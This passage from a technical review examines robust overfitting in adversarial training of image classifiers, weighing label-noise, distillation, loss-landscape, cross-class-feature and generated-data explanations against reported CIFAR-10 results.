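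In two further experiments, which used adversarial training itself, robust overfitting decreased as the training radius shrank on 5,000 random images. At ε = 8/255, it also decreased when the training set contained only high-quality images. Dong and colleagues measured an image's quality by the average probability that ten robust networks gave to its correct label when the image was unaltered. Both results match the predictions, but they would also occur if hard images caused overfitting simply because networks memorize them.

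### Epoch-wise double descent

In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, is like the curve described earlier, but with longer training instead of larger networks. If adversarial training contains label noise, robust error should also fall a second time after very long training.

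Dong and colleagues looked for double descent by adversarially training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using a fixed learning rate and no weight decay. For a WRN-28-5, robust test error fell, rose as in ordinary robust overfitting, and fell again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network, the error fell and then rose, and for a small network it fell throughout training. Network size has the same effect in ordinary training with noisy labels.

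The later result corrects Rice and colleagues' view that robust overfitting and epoch-wise double descent are separate phenomena. They held this view because robust error kept getting worse when they trained for longer. But most of their runs lasted 200 epochs, so they could easily have stopped before the error fell a second time.

However, the second fall appeared with several learning-rate schedules but not with the usual abrupt cuts, at least within 1,000 epochs. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very low learning rate late in training delays it. They measured robust error in these runs with PGD-10, so somebody should confirm the second fall with AutoAttack.

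A second fall in the error is also only indirect evidence of label noise, because other sources of variation between trained networks might produce the same curve. It helps in practice only if the error ends up below its first minimum, which early stopping reaches with a small fraction of the compute. Dong and colleagues don't claim that the error falls that far.

### Softer labels from a teacher

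Softer labels are the obvious remedy for overconfident ones. Dong and colleagues use distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs. They first train a teacher network with standard adversarial training, then train a student network of the same design on attacked images labelled with the teacher's probabilities.

The method adjusts the teacher's probabilities in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. It then mixes the result with the original label:

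new label = λ · (teacher's probabilities at temperature T) + (1 − λ) · (original label)

In a four-class example where the teacher's logits are (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the teacher gives that class a probability of 86%. A temperature of T = 1.47 lowers this to 74%. Mixing the result with the original label at λ = 0.8 gives the correct class 0.8 × 74% + 20% = 79%, the second class 15%, and the other two 4% and 2%. Temperature mainly corrects the teacher's confidence when its prediction is right, while mixing helps when the prediction is wrong, because it moves some probability back to the original label.

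Dong and colleagues choose T and λ by attacking a set of validation images and finding the values that give the highest probability to the images' labels. In theory, this score is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But the attacked validation images presumably keep their original labels too, and the paper argues that such labels are noisy. The procedure therefore fits the teacher to the labels people gave the unaltered images, which may not match the true probabilities after an attack.

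It still works well. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints. The fixed version uses T = 2 and λ = 0.5, which come from earlier work. The network is a ResNet-18 unless stated otherwise.

| Dataset and training | Original labels | Soft labels, fixed T and λ | Soft labels, chosen T and λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.35 → 41.42 | 48.76 → 46.33 | 49.05 → 48.80 |
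| CIFAR-100, PGD | 24.79 → 19.75 | 25.77 → 23.58 | 26.36 → 26.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 17.20 → 15.40 | 17.86 → 17.18 | 18.29 → 18.39 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, WRN-34-10 | 52.29 → 46.04 | 53.11 → 50.97 | 54.17 → 53.71 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.50 → 45.53 | 48.74 → 47.52 | 48.75 → 48.39 |

On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the method cut the overfitting gap from 5.93 points to 0.25 and raised the best robust accuracy by 1.70 points. Standard accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%. With TRADES, the method greatly reduced the loss of robustness late in training but barely improved the best checkpoint, so it adds little beyond early stopping. The main drawback is having to train a second network.

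These results don't prove that the original labels were wrong, because soft labels also stop the network from becoming very confident, which could reduce memorization whatever the true probabilities are. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* argues both that full confidence is inappropriate for attacked images near the decision boundary and that memorizing fully confident labels for them causes robust overfitting. Its method penalizes overconfident predictions by comparing them with the network's own earlier predictions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a WRN-32-10, this method reduced the gap under AutoAttack from 5.77 to 1.89 points, and NoiLIn reduced it to 1.88. Although the first method makes the labels more informative and NoiLIn adds random errors to them, both keep the network from settling on a fixed, fully confident label.

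### Why robust teachers can fail

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* found that, among publicly available robust networks used as teachers, those with higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack tended to produce less robust students. This result is unexpected if soft labels help because they are closer to the truth, since a more robust teacher should then provide better ones.

The researchers explain this with training images they call robustly unlearnable. They trained 60 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and used each network's most robust checkpoint. An image was unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks got it wrong. There were 8,979 such images for a small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for a ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a WRN-34-10.

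Larger networks can learn most of these images, so the researchers conclude that the images aren't corrupted. This is evidence against wrong labels as the main reason an image is hard, since using a larger network doesn't correct the label. But larger networks also memorize more easily, so some of the difference between larger and smaller networks could come from memorization before the best checkpoint.

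On this account, a teacher does damage when it is confident about images the student can't learn. Suppose there are two classes, and the student finds no robust feature in an image, so it gives each class 50%. If the teacher also gives each class 50%, the student has no pressure to change, but if the teacher gives one class 99%, training keeps pushing the student's probability for that class upward. The student can raise it only by memorizing accidental details of that image, which an attacker can then exploit on new images.

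The study proves this for a two-layer network that can't represent one of two robust features. When a few training images depend on that feature, training with either a confident teacher or ordinary hard labels eventually raises robust test error to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With an uncertain teacher, or without such images, the error approaches zero. The proof assumes that the student can't represent the feature, so it doesn't show how common this limitation is in practice.

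The experiments suggest that they matter. The researchers replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting got worse with plain PGD training and with a confident teacher, while robust test accuracy stayed stable with an uncertain one. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, measuring uncertainty by entropy, which runs from 0 for complete confidence to 2.3 for an even guess among ten classes:

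| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's standard accuracy (%) | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Student's final accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Drop in robust accuracy after the peak (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The two teachers differ in design and training as well as entropy, so the table alone can't isolate the cause. The correlation across many teachers supports the explanation, and so does a test that used a student's own earlier versions as teachers. In that test, the best checkpoint reduced overfitting, while the last checkpoint, which had already overfitted, made it worse.

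These findings complicate the label-noise account. When a highly robust teacher confidently labels a difficult image of a ship "ship", the label may match the true probabilities, yet it still harms a smaller student. The harm in that case depends on whether the student can learn the image. Implicit label noise could still contribute to overfitting, but the mismatch between label and truth isn't enough to predict which labels will cause it.

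### Label noise and the overestimation gap

None of these studies was designed to test whether label noise makes PGD overstate robustness, but some report accuracy under both AutoAttack and another gradient-based attack, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points. None of the weaker attacks is PGD-10, so the figures aren't strictly overestimation gaps.

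| Labels used in training | Weaker attack | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PGD-1000 | 3.29 | 1.58 |
| Soft, chosen T and λ | PGD-1000 | 3.00 | 2.91 |
| Original | 100-step CW | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Changed at random (NoiLIn) | 100-step CW | 2.47 | 2.43 |
| From a confident teacher | PGD-20 | not given | 1.78 |
| From an uncertain teacher | PGD-20 | not given | 4.38 |

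If implicit label noise caused much of the overestimation, softer labels should narrow the difference. At the best checkpoint they narrowed it by only 0.29 points, and at the last checkpoint the difference was wider with soft labels than with the original ones. It was also wider for students of the uncertain teacher. This may be partly because those networks had more robustness to overstate. Lee and colleagues' equally softened labels also widened the difference.

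The kind of wrong label may also matter. When Zhang and colleagues swapped labels only between easily confused classes, the network seemed much more robust under the CW attack. They attribute this apparent robustness to masked gradients. This resembles the data-quality study's experiment with competing classes.

A direct test would take little compute. One could permanently mislabel a known share of CIFAR-10 images, at random in one series of training runs and between similar classes in another, then compare accuracy under PGD-10 and AutoAttack at each network's best checkpoint.

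## What else could explain robust overfitting?

Several explanations of robust overfitting concern the network's weights, the features it relies on or the training objective, rather than the quality of the training images. Some would be alternatives to the data-quality account, but others may describe the same process at another level, because a network has to change its weights and features to memorize hard images.

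### Sharp loss landscapes

The loss around a network's final weights is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect it, and sharp if they raise it steeply. One possible explanation for robust overfitting is that training ends in a sharp region, where the weights fit the training images so precisely that the fit doesn't carry over to new ones.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (a different group from those behind TRADES and NoiLIn) looked for this on CIFAR-10 in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*. They moved the weights of a ResNet-18 along a random direction and ran PGD-10 again at each point. The loss was fairly flat around the best checkpoint and sharper around the last. Part of this may just be confidence, because a network that grows more confident late in training would look sharper for that reason alone. Doubling all the logits,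 for example, changes no decisions but roughly doubles the loss from any mistakes that appear when the weights move.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to flatten the landscape directly. It shifts the weights much as MLCAT does, but for all images, so training favours solutions whose neighbours also have a low loss. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 6.1 points from the best checkpoint to the last with plain PGD training and by 0.3 points with weight perturbation. For a WRN-34-10, the drops were 6.6 and 0.6 points. Weight perturbation also raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, by 2.0 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.8 points for the WRN-34-10.

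Averaging the weights from many training steps is a gentler way to reach a flat region, and it greatly reduced robust overfitting in the weight-averaging study described earlier. Zhang, Gao and colleagues instead use the averaged network as a "mean teacher" for the network in training. After every step, each of the teacher's weights becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the network's corresponding weight, so the teacher averages over roughly the last two or three epochs. From the first learning-rate cut onwards, they add a consistency loss, which penalizes the difference between the network's prediction on an attacked image and the teacher's prediction on the unaltered one.

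| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Train–test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.62 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| Distillation plus weight averaging | 83.63 | 49.22 | 20.77 |
| Mean teacher from epoch 100 | 83.56 | 50.75 | 17.41 |
| Mean teacher from epoch 1 | 79.46 | 49.63 | 13.23 |

The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images at the last checkpoint, not the overfitting gap used so far. This difference can shrink just because the network fits the training images less well. Starting the mean teacher at epoch 1 gave the smallest difference but a less robust network than starting at epoch 100.

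Zhang and colleagues found that, with the consistency loss in place, averaging the mean teacher's weights barely changed the train–test gap. Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss, which resembles training on soft labels because it pulls the network towards another network's probabilities. The mean teacher's success is therefore at least as much evidence for softer targets as for flatter loss landscapes.

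Flatness describes the result of training but doesn't explain what causes it. Memorizing a hard image probably takes a precise adjustment of the weights that does little for other images, and thousands of such adjustments could make the loss landscape sharp. If so, the flatness and data-quality explanations are compatible. The weight perturbation results also confirm that hard images alone aren't enough to cause a decline, as the SAM results had suggested.

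### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss of cross-class features, which are features that several classes share. In CIFAR-10, for example, automobiles and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help a network rule out the other eight classes but not choose between these two. Early in training, learning about wheels lowers the loss. Later, when the loss is already low, the wheels on a car still raise the score for "truck", although the label assigns "truck" a probability of zero. The network can reduce its training loss further by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. When an attack disturbs those features, the network then has fewer others to rely on.

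To measure this, they split the score for each class into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They average the contributions over attacked test images of that class and compare each pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs. The table follows CAS and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from epoch 10 to the best checkpoint and then to the last:

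| Training ε | CAS | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 → 25.6 → 9.0 | 36.9 → 47.8 → 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 → 18.9 → 8.7 | 29.8 → 38.7 → 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 → 17.5 → 8.4 | 23.8 → 31.3 → 28.1 |

At ε = 8/255, the average similarity between two classes falls from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. Wei and colleagues also compared radii from 2/255 to 8/255. At 2/255, the best and last checkpoints used shared features to about the same extent. The difference between the checkpoints grew with the radius, as did robust overfitting. They found the same late decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a small vision transformer.

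They argue that robust overfitting eases above 8/255 because the network never learns many shared features and so has fewer to lose. The table only partly supports this. Robust accuracy falls by 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 points at the three radii, but it also starts lower each time, apparently because each network is tested against attacks at its own training radius. As a share of starting accuracy, the fall is 10% to 12% at all three radii.

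CAS alone is also a poor guide to robustness. At every radius, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the epoch-10 checkpoint, yet it is more robust. So shared features can't be the only thing that affects robustness. A falling CAS could also be a by-product of memorization.

Wei and colleagues support their account with a small mathematical model. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. A feature that is present has a random value with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to the shared ones, and trains against attacks of size ε. They prove that w₁ stays positive for every ε below μ/2, but that w₂ drops to zero above some smaller threshold. Working through their loss gives that threshold as

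ε₀ = μ/2 − σ/(2√π)

The threshold is lower for shared features because each one helps distinguish the correct class from only one wrong class, and the loss depends on whichever wrong class is closer to being predicted. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the trained model stops using the shared features at ε = 0.36 and keeps using the unshared ones up to ε = 0.5.

According to a second theorem, shared features always help robust classification, but its formula compares the correct class with only one rival class at a time. The network classifies an image correctly only if the correct class outscores both rivals. In the same example with ε = 0.4, giving shared features as much weight as the others raises the chance of outscoring one particular rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of outscoring both from 66% to 57%. In this model, training drops the shared features at about the point where they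 stop being useful. The theory therefore doesn't show that dropping them does harm, and that claim depends on the experiments.

The remedy is softer labels, which let "truck" keep a little probability when a car has visible wheels. With distillation, both CAS and robust accuracy were nearly the same at the best and last checkpoints. This explanation overlaps with the idea of implicit label noise, since both treat fully confident labels as the problem. It conflicts more with the data-quality study, which counts features common to airplanes and ships as part of what makes an image low-quality. If shared features are useful, it is better to keep those images and soften their labels. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since softening the labels of hard images raised robust accuracy more than removing the hardest tenth did.

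### Features that are robust only on the training data

A feature counts as robust if it still indicates the right class after an attack. Yu, Shi and colleagues call a feature non-effective if it is robust for training images but not for test images. As the network fits the training set more closely than the test set, it picks up more non-effective features, until they dominate what it learns and robust test accuracy falls.

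Yu and colleagues' main experiment follows up the MLCAT study, which found that small-loss images drive robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, from epoch 100 onwards, changed how they treated images with a loss below 1.5. Leaving these images out greatly reduced robust overfitting, but it remained severe when they kept the images and stopped attacking them. They concluded that robust overfitting is caused by the images, not the perturbations.

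That conclusion is too strong. Training on unaltered images doesn't teach a network to withstand attacks, so a network that sees more and more of them should lose robustness whatever the images contain. A later experiment, in which the researchers varied the attack radius on small-loss images only, shows how large this effect is. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard test radius of 8/255, and the amount by which accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack exceeds it:

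| Training radius for small-loss images | AutoAttack, best → last (%) | Drop (points) | PGD excess at best checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.17 → 36.61 | 8.56 | 5.58 |
| 8/255 | 47.74 → 41.42 | 6.32 | 4.22 |
| 12/255 | 48.59 → 45.36 | 3.23 | 6.21 |
| 16/255 | 49.11 → 46.24 | 2.87 | 7.24 |
| 24/255 | 46.86 → 44.63 | 2.23 | 7.85 |

When the small-loss images were not attacked at all, robustness fell more than in normal training. Stronger attacks reduced the drop, but the network still lost 2.9 points at a radius of 16/255, so the paper overstates this when it describes "almost no" robust overfitting beyond such a radius. The result still supports the MLCAT study's suggestion that attacks on well-fitted images have become too weak for the network to learn anything from them.

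The last column shows that PGD overstated robustness more as robust overfitting shrank, which the paper doesn't discuss. This effect was larger with the study's other remedy, which applies random image changes to small-loss images to limit their share of each batch. With the strictest limit, the overfitting drop fell from 6.2 points to 1.9, but the PGD excess at the best checkpoint rose from 4.4 points to 10.8. Accuracy under PGD rose by almost four points, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.6. This pattern would be surprising if robust overfitting and overstated robustness had a common cause.

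Non-effective features add little to the data-quality explanation. Describing a feature as robust in training but not in testing nearly restates robust overfitting, and the study infers these features from accuracy curves without identifying any. They could easily be the accidental details that a network memorizes in hard images. The study also uses them to explain why strengthening and weakening the training on small-loss images both seem to work. However, the apparent success of GAIRAT, one of its two examples, depends on PGD tests, so there may be less of a contradiction to explain.

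### An attacker with the wrong objective

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In principle, the attacker tries to maximise the classification error and the network is trained to minimise it, which makes training a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But the classification error changes only in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so adversarial training replaces it with a smooth surrogate, usually cross-entropy, for both sides.

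This is reasonable for the network but not for the attacker. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. The average cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. The network limits its error rate by lowering this bound, but when the attacker raises the bound, the error rate need not rise.

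An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that would fool the network. Suppose the attacker can choose between two perturbations in a ten-class problem. Under the first, the network gives the correct class 12% and every other class just under 10%, so it is still right, with a loss of 2.12. Under the second, it gives the correct class 45% and a wrong class 50%, so it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. The attacker picks the first because its loss is higher.

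The proposed method, BETA (best targeted attack), gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, it searches for the perturbation that maximises the margin z_j − z_y, the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct one. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin over all wrong classes. A positive margin means the image is misclassified, so the attacker is now directly optimising for misclassification. The network still trains on the cross-entropy of the resulting image, so the two sides optimise different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum. BETA needs one search per wrong class, or nine for each CIFAR-10 image, though these can run in parallel.

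The paper claims that this form of training eliminates robust overfitting. Separately, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses BETA to evaluate robustness, and compares its estimates of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with those from targeted Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. BETA and targeted Auto-PGD use 30 iterations and one start, while AutoAttack runs all four of its attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts.

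This comparison measures how closely BETA matches the results of AutoAttack, which needs much more computation, on networks that are already trained. Close agreement would make BETA a good attack for the computation it uses, but would not show whether training with BETA makes networks more robust or stops them overfitting. Agreement is also unsurprising, because AutoAttack's strongest component likewise attacks each wrong class through a difference of logits. The comparison uses a version of AutoAttack with more restarts than the standard one, which exaggerates any reduction in computation.

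The surrogate argument explains overstated robustness better than it explains robust overfitting. It fits Croce and Hein's finding that, averaged over many defences, the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. But it doesn't explain the timing of robust overfitting, since the attacker uses the same surrogate throughout training while robustness first rises and then falls. The surrogate also can't cause robust overfitting on its own, because the decline disappeared in Dong and colleagues' runs without low-quality images, and nearly disappeared with SAM, even though the attacks in training still maximised cross-entropy. The surrogate could still make overfitting worse by steering the attack away from the perturbations that matter most for hard images. Training with BETA on the high-quality and low-quality halves of CIFAR-10 would show whether the attacker's objective and image quality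 have separate effects.

### Learning the true features and memorizing the rest

A good explanation should also account for standard accuracy, which usually holds steady or improves while robust accuracy falls. Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove that good standard accuracy and robust overfitting can arise together.

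Their construction starts with a network that classifies unaltered images well but isn't robust. Within the perturbation radius around each training image, it replaces the network's answer with the correct label. The combined classifier has perfect robust training accuracy and nearly unchanged standard accuracy, but no robustness on new images. Memorizing N training images of D values each in this way takes only about N × D additional weights, whereas a truly robust classifier can need a number that grows exponentially with D in the worst case. For CIFAR-10, though, N × D is about 154 million, more weights than any network discussed here is likely to have, so real networks must be doing something that needs fewer weights.

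The construction shows that such a classifier exists, not that training finds it. For that, Li and Li analyse a two-layer network on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains the true signal, which points one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. The remaining patches contain random noise. The attack can change only the signal patch, and it is almost strong enough to erase it. Training then goes through three stages:

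1. The network learns the signal, which is stronger than the noise.
2. Learning of the signal stalls, because the attack leaves so little of it in the training images.
3. The network lowers its loss further by memorizing the noise in each training image, which the attack doesn't touch.

The partly learned signal is enough to classify new, unattacked images. On an attacked new image, the signal is almost gone and the memorized noise doesn't help, so robust test error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network had 98.5% standard test accuracy and 100% robust training accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy.

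The theory matches the difference between standard and robust accuracy well, and its stages resemble the order in which Liu and colleagues saw models learn easy and hard images. But it depends on extreme assumptions. A real attack can alter the background of a photograph as well as the object. In the simulation, the attack was exactly as strong as the signal, so it could erase the signal completely. The theorem also describes the end of training, so it proves that there is a gap between training and test accuracy, but not that robust test accuracy peaks earlier.

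This theory treats all examples as equal in quality, but it may be compatible with the data-quality account, because its assumption that the signal barely exceeds the attack is a fair description of a hard image. If an image had a much stronger signal, that signal would survive the attack, and the network would be less likely to memorize noise. For a mixed dataset, the theory would probably predict that the network memorizes mainly the hard images. It also suggests that anything that interrupts the third stage, such as early stopping, would reduce robust overfitting.

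*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result for squared loss. If a sufficiently smooth function fits its training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, its robust error must be higher on new data than on the training data. But the guaranteed difference shrinks as the perturbation radius grows, and it remains when there is no attack. The result therefore supports a link between memorized noise and overfitting in general, but doesn't explain why adversarial training is especially prone to overfitting.

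### Too little regularization for the radius

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, replace the network with kernel regression, a simpler method of fitting smooth curves to data that approximates very wide networks. A penalty λ discourages complicated curves. Their analysis makes a distinct prediction, which is that the outcome depends on how λ compares with the square of the perturbation radius:

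- If λ is much smaller than ε², adversarial training gives a higher test error and a steeper function than ordinary regression.
- If λ is of the order of ε², it can do better than ordinary regression on both counts.
- If λ is much larger than ε² but still small, the two are about equal.

An example with two training points shows why. Ordinary regression can join them with nearly a straight line. Adversarial training pushes the function to stay constant around each point, so with almost no penalty it makes the curve flat at both ends. The curve must still connect the two values, and a smooth cubic that starts and ends flat is 1.5 times as steep in the middle as the straight line. This makes a test point in the middle easier to attack. A larger λ lets the curve be less flat at the training points.

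If this carried over to networks, doubling the radius would call for about four times as much regularization. Zhang and Li's experiments don't test that rule on a network. In their simulations, adversarial training overfitted and early stopping helped. On pairs of handwritten digits, where they added random noise to the images instead of attacking them, moderate regularization was usually slightly better than almost none. But even with almost none, the noisy images gave better results than ordinary regression, contrary to the theory. Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems caused this discrepancy.

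The analysis also predicts that error on unaltered data rises when regularization is too weak, whereas networks that show robust overfitting usually keep their standard accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that a weight penalty strong enough to remove robust overfitting constrained the network too much to be useful. Curves that are flat at the training points and steep between them may well contribute to robust overfitting, but the theory doesn't depend on hard images, so it can't explain why removing them matters.

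### What each account predicts

Few of these studies state what should happen when low-quality images are removed or the network is made larger, so several entries in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanisms. "Less" and "more" mean less and more robust overfitting.

| Account | Low-quality images removed | ε reduced | Network enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized hard images | Less | Less | Unclear: it can learn more of them, but also memorize more |
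| Sharp loss landscape | No prediction by itself | No prediction by itself | No prediction by itself |
| Lost cross-class features | Unclear | Less | No prediction |
| Features robust only in training | Less, if the network would have fitted those images closely | Less | More, if it fits the training set better |
| Surrogate loss | Little change | No clear prediction | Little change |
| True signal plus memorized noise | Less, if the remaining signals are well above ε | Less | More at first, less only at enormous sizes |
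| Too little regularization | Little change | Less | No prediction |

Experiments that remove training images best distinguish between these explanations. When Dong and colleagues removed images, robust overfitting depended on which ones they removed. This is evidence against the surrogate loss or weak regularization being a complete explanation, because either would apply equally to both reduced datasets. The loss landscape and cross-class explanations haven't been tested this way, because none of the studies measured sharpness or CAS in networks trained with and without low-quality images. Both could be measured using only saved checkpoints.

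Reducing ε is the best-tested intervention, but it is the least informative because nearly every account predicts that it will weaken robust overfitting. Robust overfitting does weaken at small radii in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and the MLCAT study.

The evidence on network size is mixed. Li and Li trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at four widths. The gap between robust training and test accuracy grew from 20.8 points at width 1 to 51.1 at width 5, then slipped to 49.5 at width 10. That fits their theory, but the gap grew early on mostly because the small networks couldn't fit the training set. In Rice and colleagues' runs, robust test accuracy fell slightly less from the best checkpoint at width 20 than at width 10. In Yu, Shi and colleagues' AutoAttack results, the effect of network size also depended on the training method. Moving from a ResNet-18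 to a WRN-34-10 hardly changed the fall with PGD training (6.1 to 6.6 points), but more than tripled it with TRADES (2.0 to 6.4). A large network may have enough capacity to fit unlikely labels even though TRADES pushes it less strongly to do so.

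## Does more or generated training data solve the problems?

Robust overfitting disappears on CIFAR-10 with enough additional training images, even when the low-quality originals stay in the training set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added 500,000 generated images. The overfitting gap under AutoAttack fell from 9.1 points to zero, and the best robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.8%. It is less clear whether this happens because there are more images, because the new images are cleaner, or because the network trains on each one less often.

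### Why robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares standard and robust learning in a simple model with two classes. Each input is a list of d numbers, scattered around one average for the first class and the opposite average for the second. At the chosen noise level, a single training example is enough for good standard accuracy, but good robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks takes many more. According to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number needed grows at least as fast as √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but the bound gives only a growth rate, not the number of images needed.

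To see where the difference comes from, suppose an input has 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier flips the signs of training examples from the second class, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the results. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the classifier is still right more than 99.9% of the time, because the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 values and leaves the correct class ahead by about 10,000.

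An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can use the sign of each weight to choose the direction of the change. None of the changes cancel out, so the score falls by about 20,000. With 25 training examples, the noise in the weights is only a fifth as large, so the same attack lowers the score by about 5,800, and the classifier withstands it almost every time.

This argument does not depend on ambiguous or mislabelled examples. It explains why a small training set limits robustness, but not why robustness peaks and then falls during training.

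### When extra data hurts

Additional images need to be related to the test images. Dong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which unrelated images reduced robustness. A likely reason is that the network has to assign every added image to one of its classes and keep that prediction stable under attack, which uses capacity but does little to help it classify the test images.

However, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) found that even unrealistic random images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, can improve robustness. The share of added images in each batch probably matters. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) tuned that share separately for three image generators, and all three then improved robustness, though by very different amounts.

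### Making, labelling and mixing the images

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect or generate images.** Early work took 500,000 real images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Later work mostly uses a diffusion model trained only on the original training set.
2. **Label them.** An ordinary classifier gives each image its most probable class, called a pseudo-label. Wang and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 with 96.15% standard accuracy. A class-conditional generator produces images of a requested class, so the request can serve as the label.
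3. **Filter them.** The classifier scores each image by its confidence. Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the highest-scoring 20% of each class, leaving one million.
4. **Mix them with the originals.** With one million generated images, 30% of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and 70% from the generated set. An epoch still contained 50,000 images, of which 15,000 were originals.

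Filtering by confidence tends to remove ambiguous images, so it makes the added dataset cleaner as well as smaller. But robust overfitting was also absent when Wang and colleagues trained on unfiltered sets of more than a million images.

These studies measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. FID describes the generated set as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular image is ambiguous or mislabelled, so it measures something different from learning stability.

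### The main results

Rebuffi and colleagues generated one million images with each of three models and trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES. Images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points, from 54.44% to 60.73%. Images from BigGAN and VDVAE, two other kinds of generator, raised it by only 1.55 and 1.07 points. Only the DDPM images stopped robustness from falling late in training, so adding a million images is not enough by itself to prevent that fall.

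To see why, they took 10,000 images of each kind and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the rest of the sample. For DDPM, 22% of the neighbours were training images and 20% were test images. For VDVAE the shares were 7% and 6%, which suggests that its images are too similar to each other or too far from the real ones. The real images from 80 Million Tiny Images did best, at 30% and 29%.

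Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images, gives less variety. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another, and 84% of CutMix images were closest to a training image, while 4% were closest to a test image. Augmentation can still help. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, 2021) combined CutMix with weight averaging and raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from about 57% to 60.07% without any new images. Mixup and CutMix prevented the late decline in robust accuracy, but cutout did not. When Wang and colleagues trained with a million images from a newer diffusion model, no augmentation beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

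The table shows how the leading results on CIFAR-10 improved, measured by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest figure.

| Study | Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, with CutMix | 1 million | WRN-70-16 | 64.20 |
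| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | WRN-70-16 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 |

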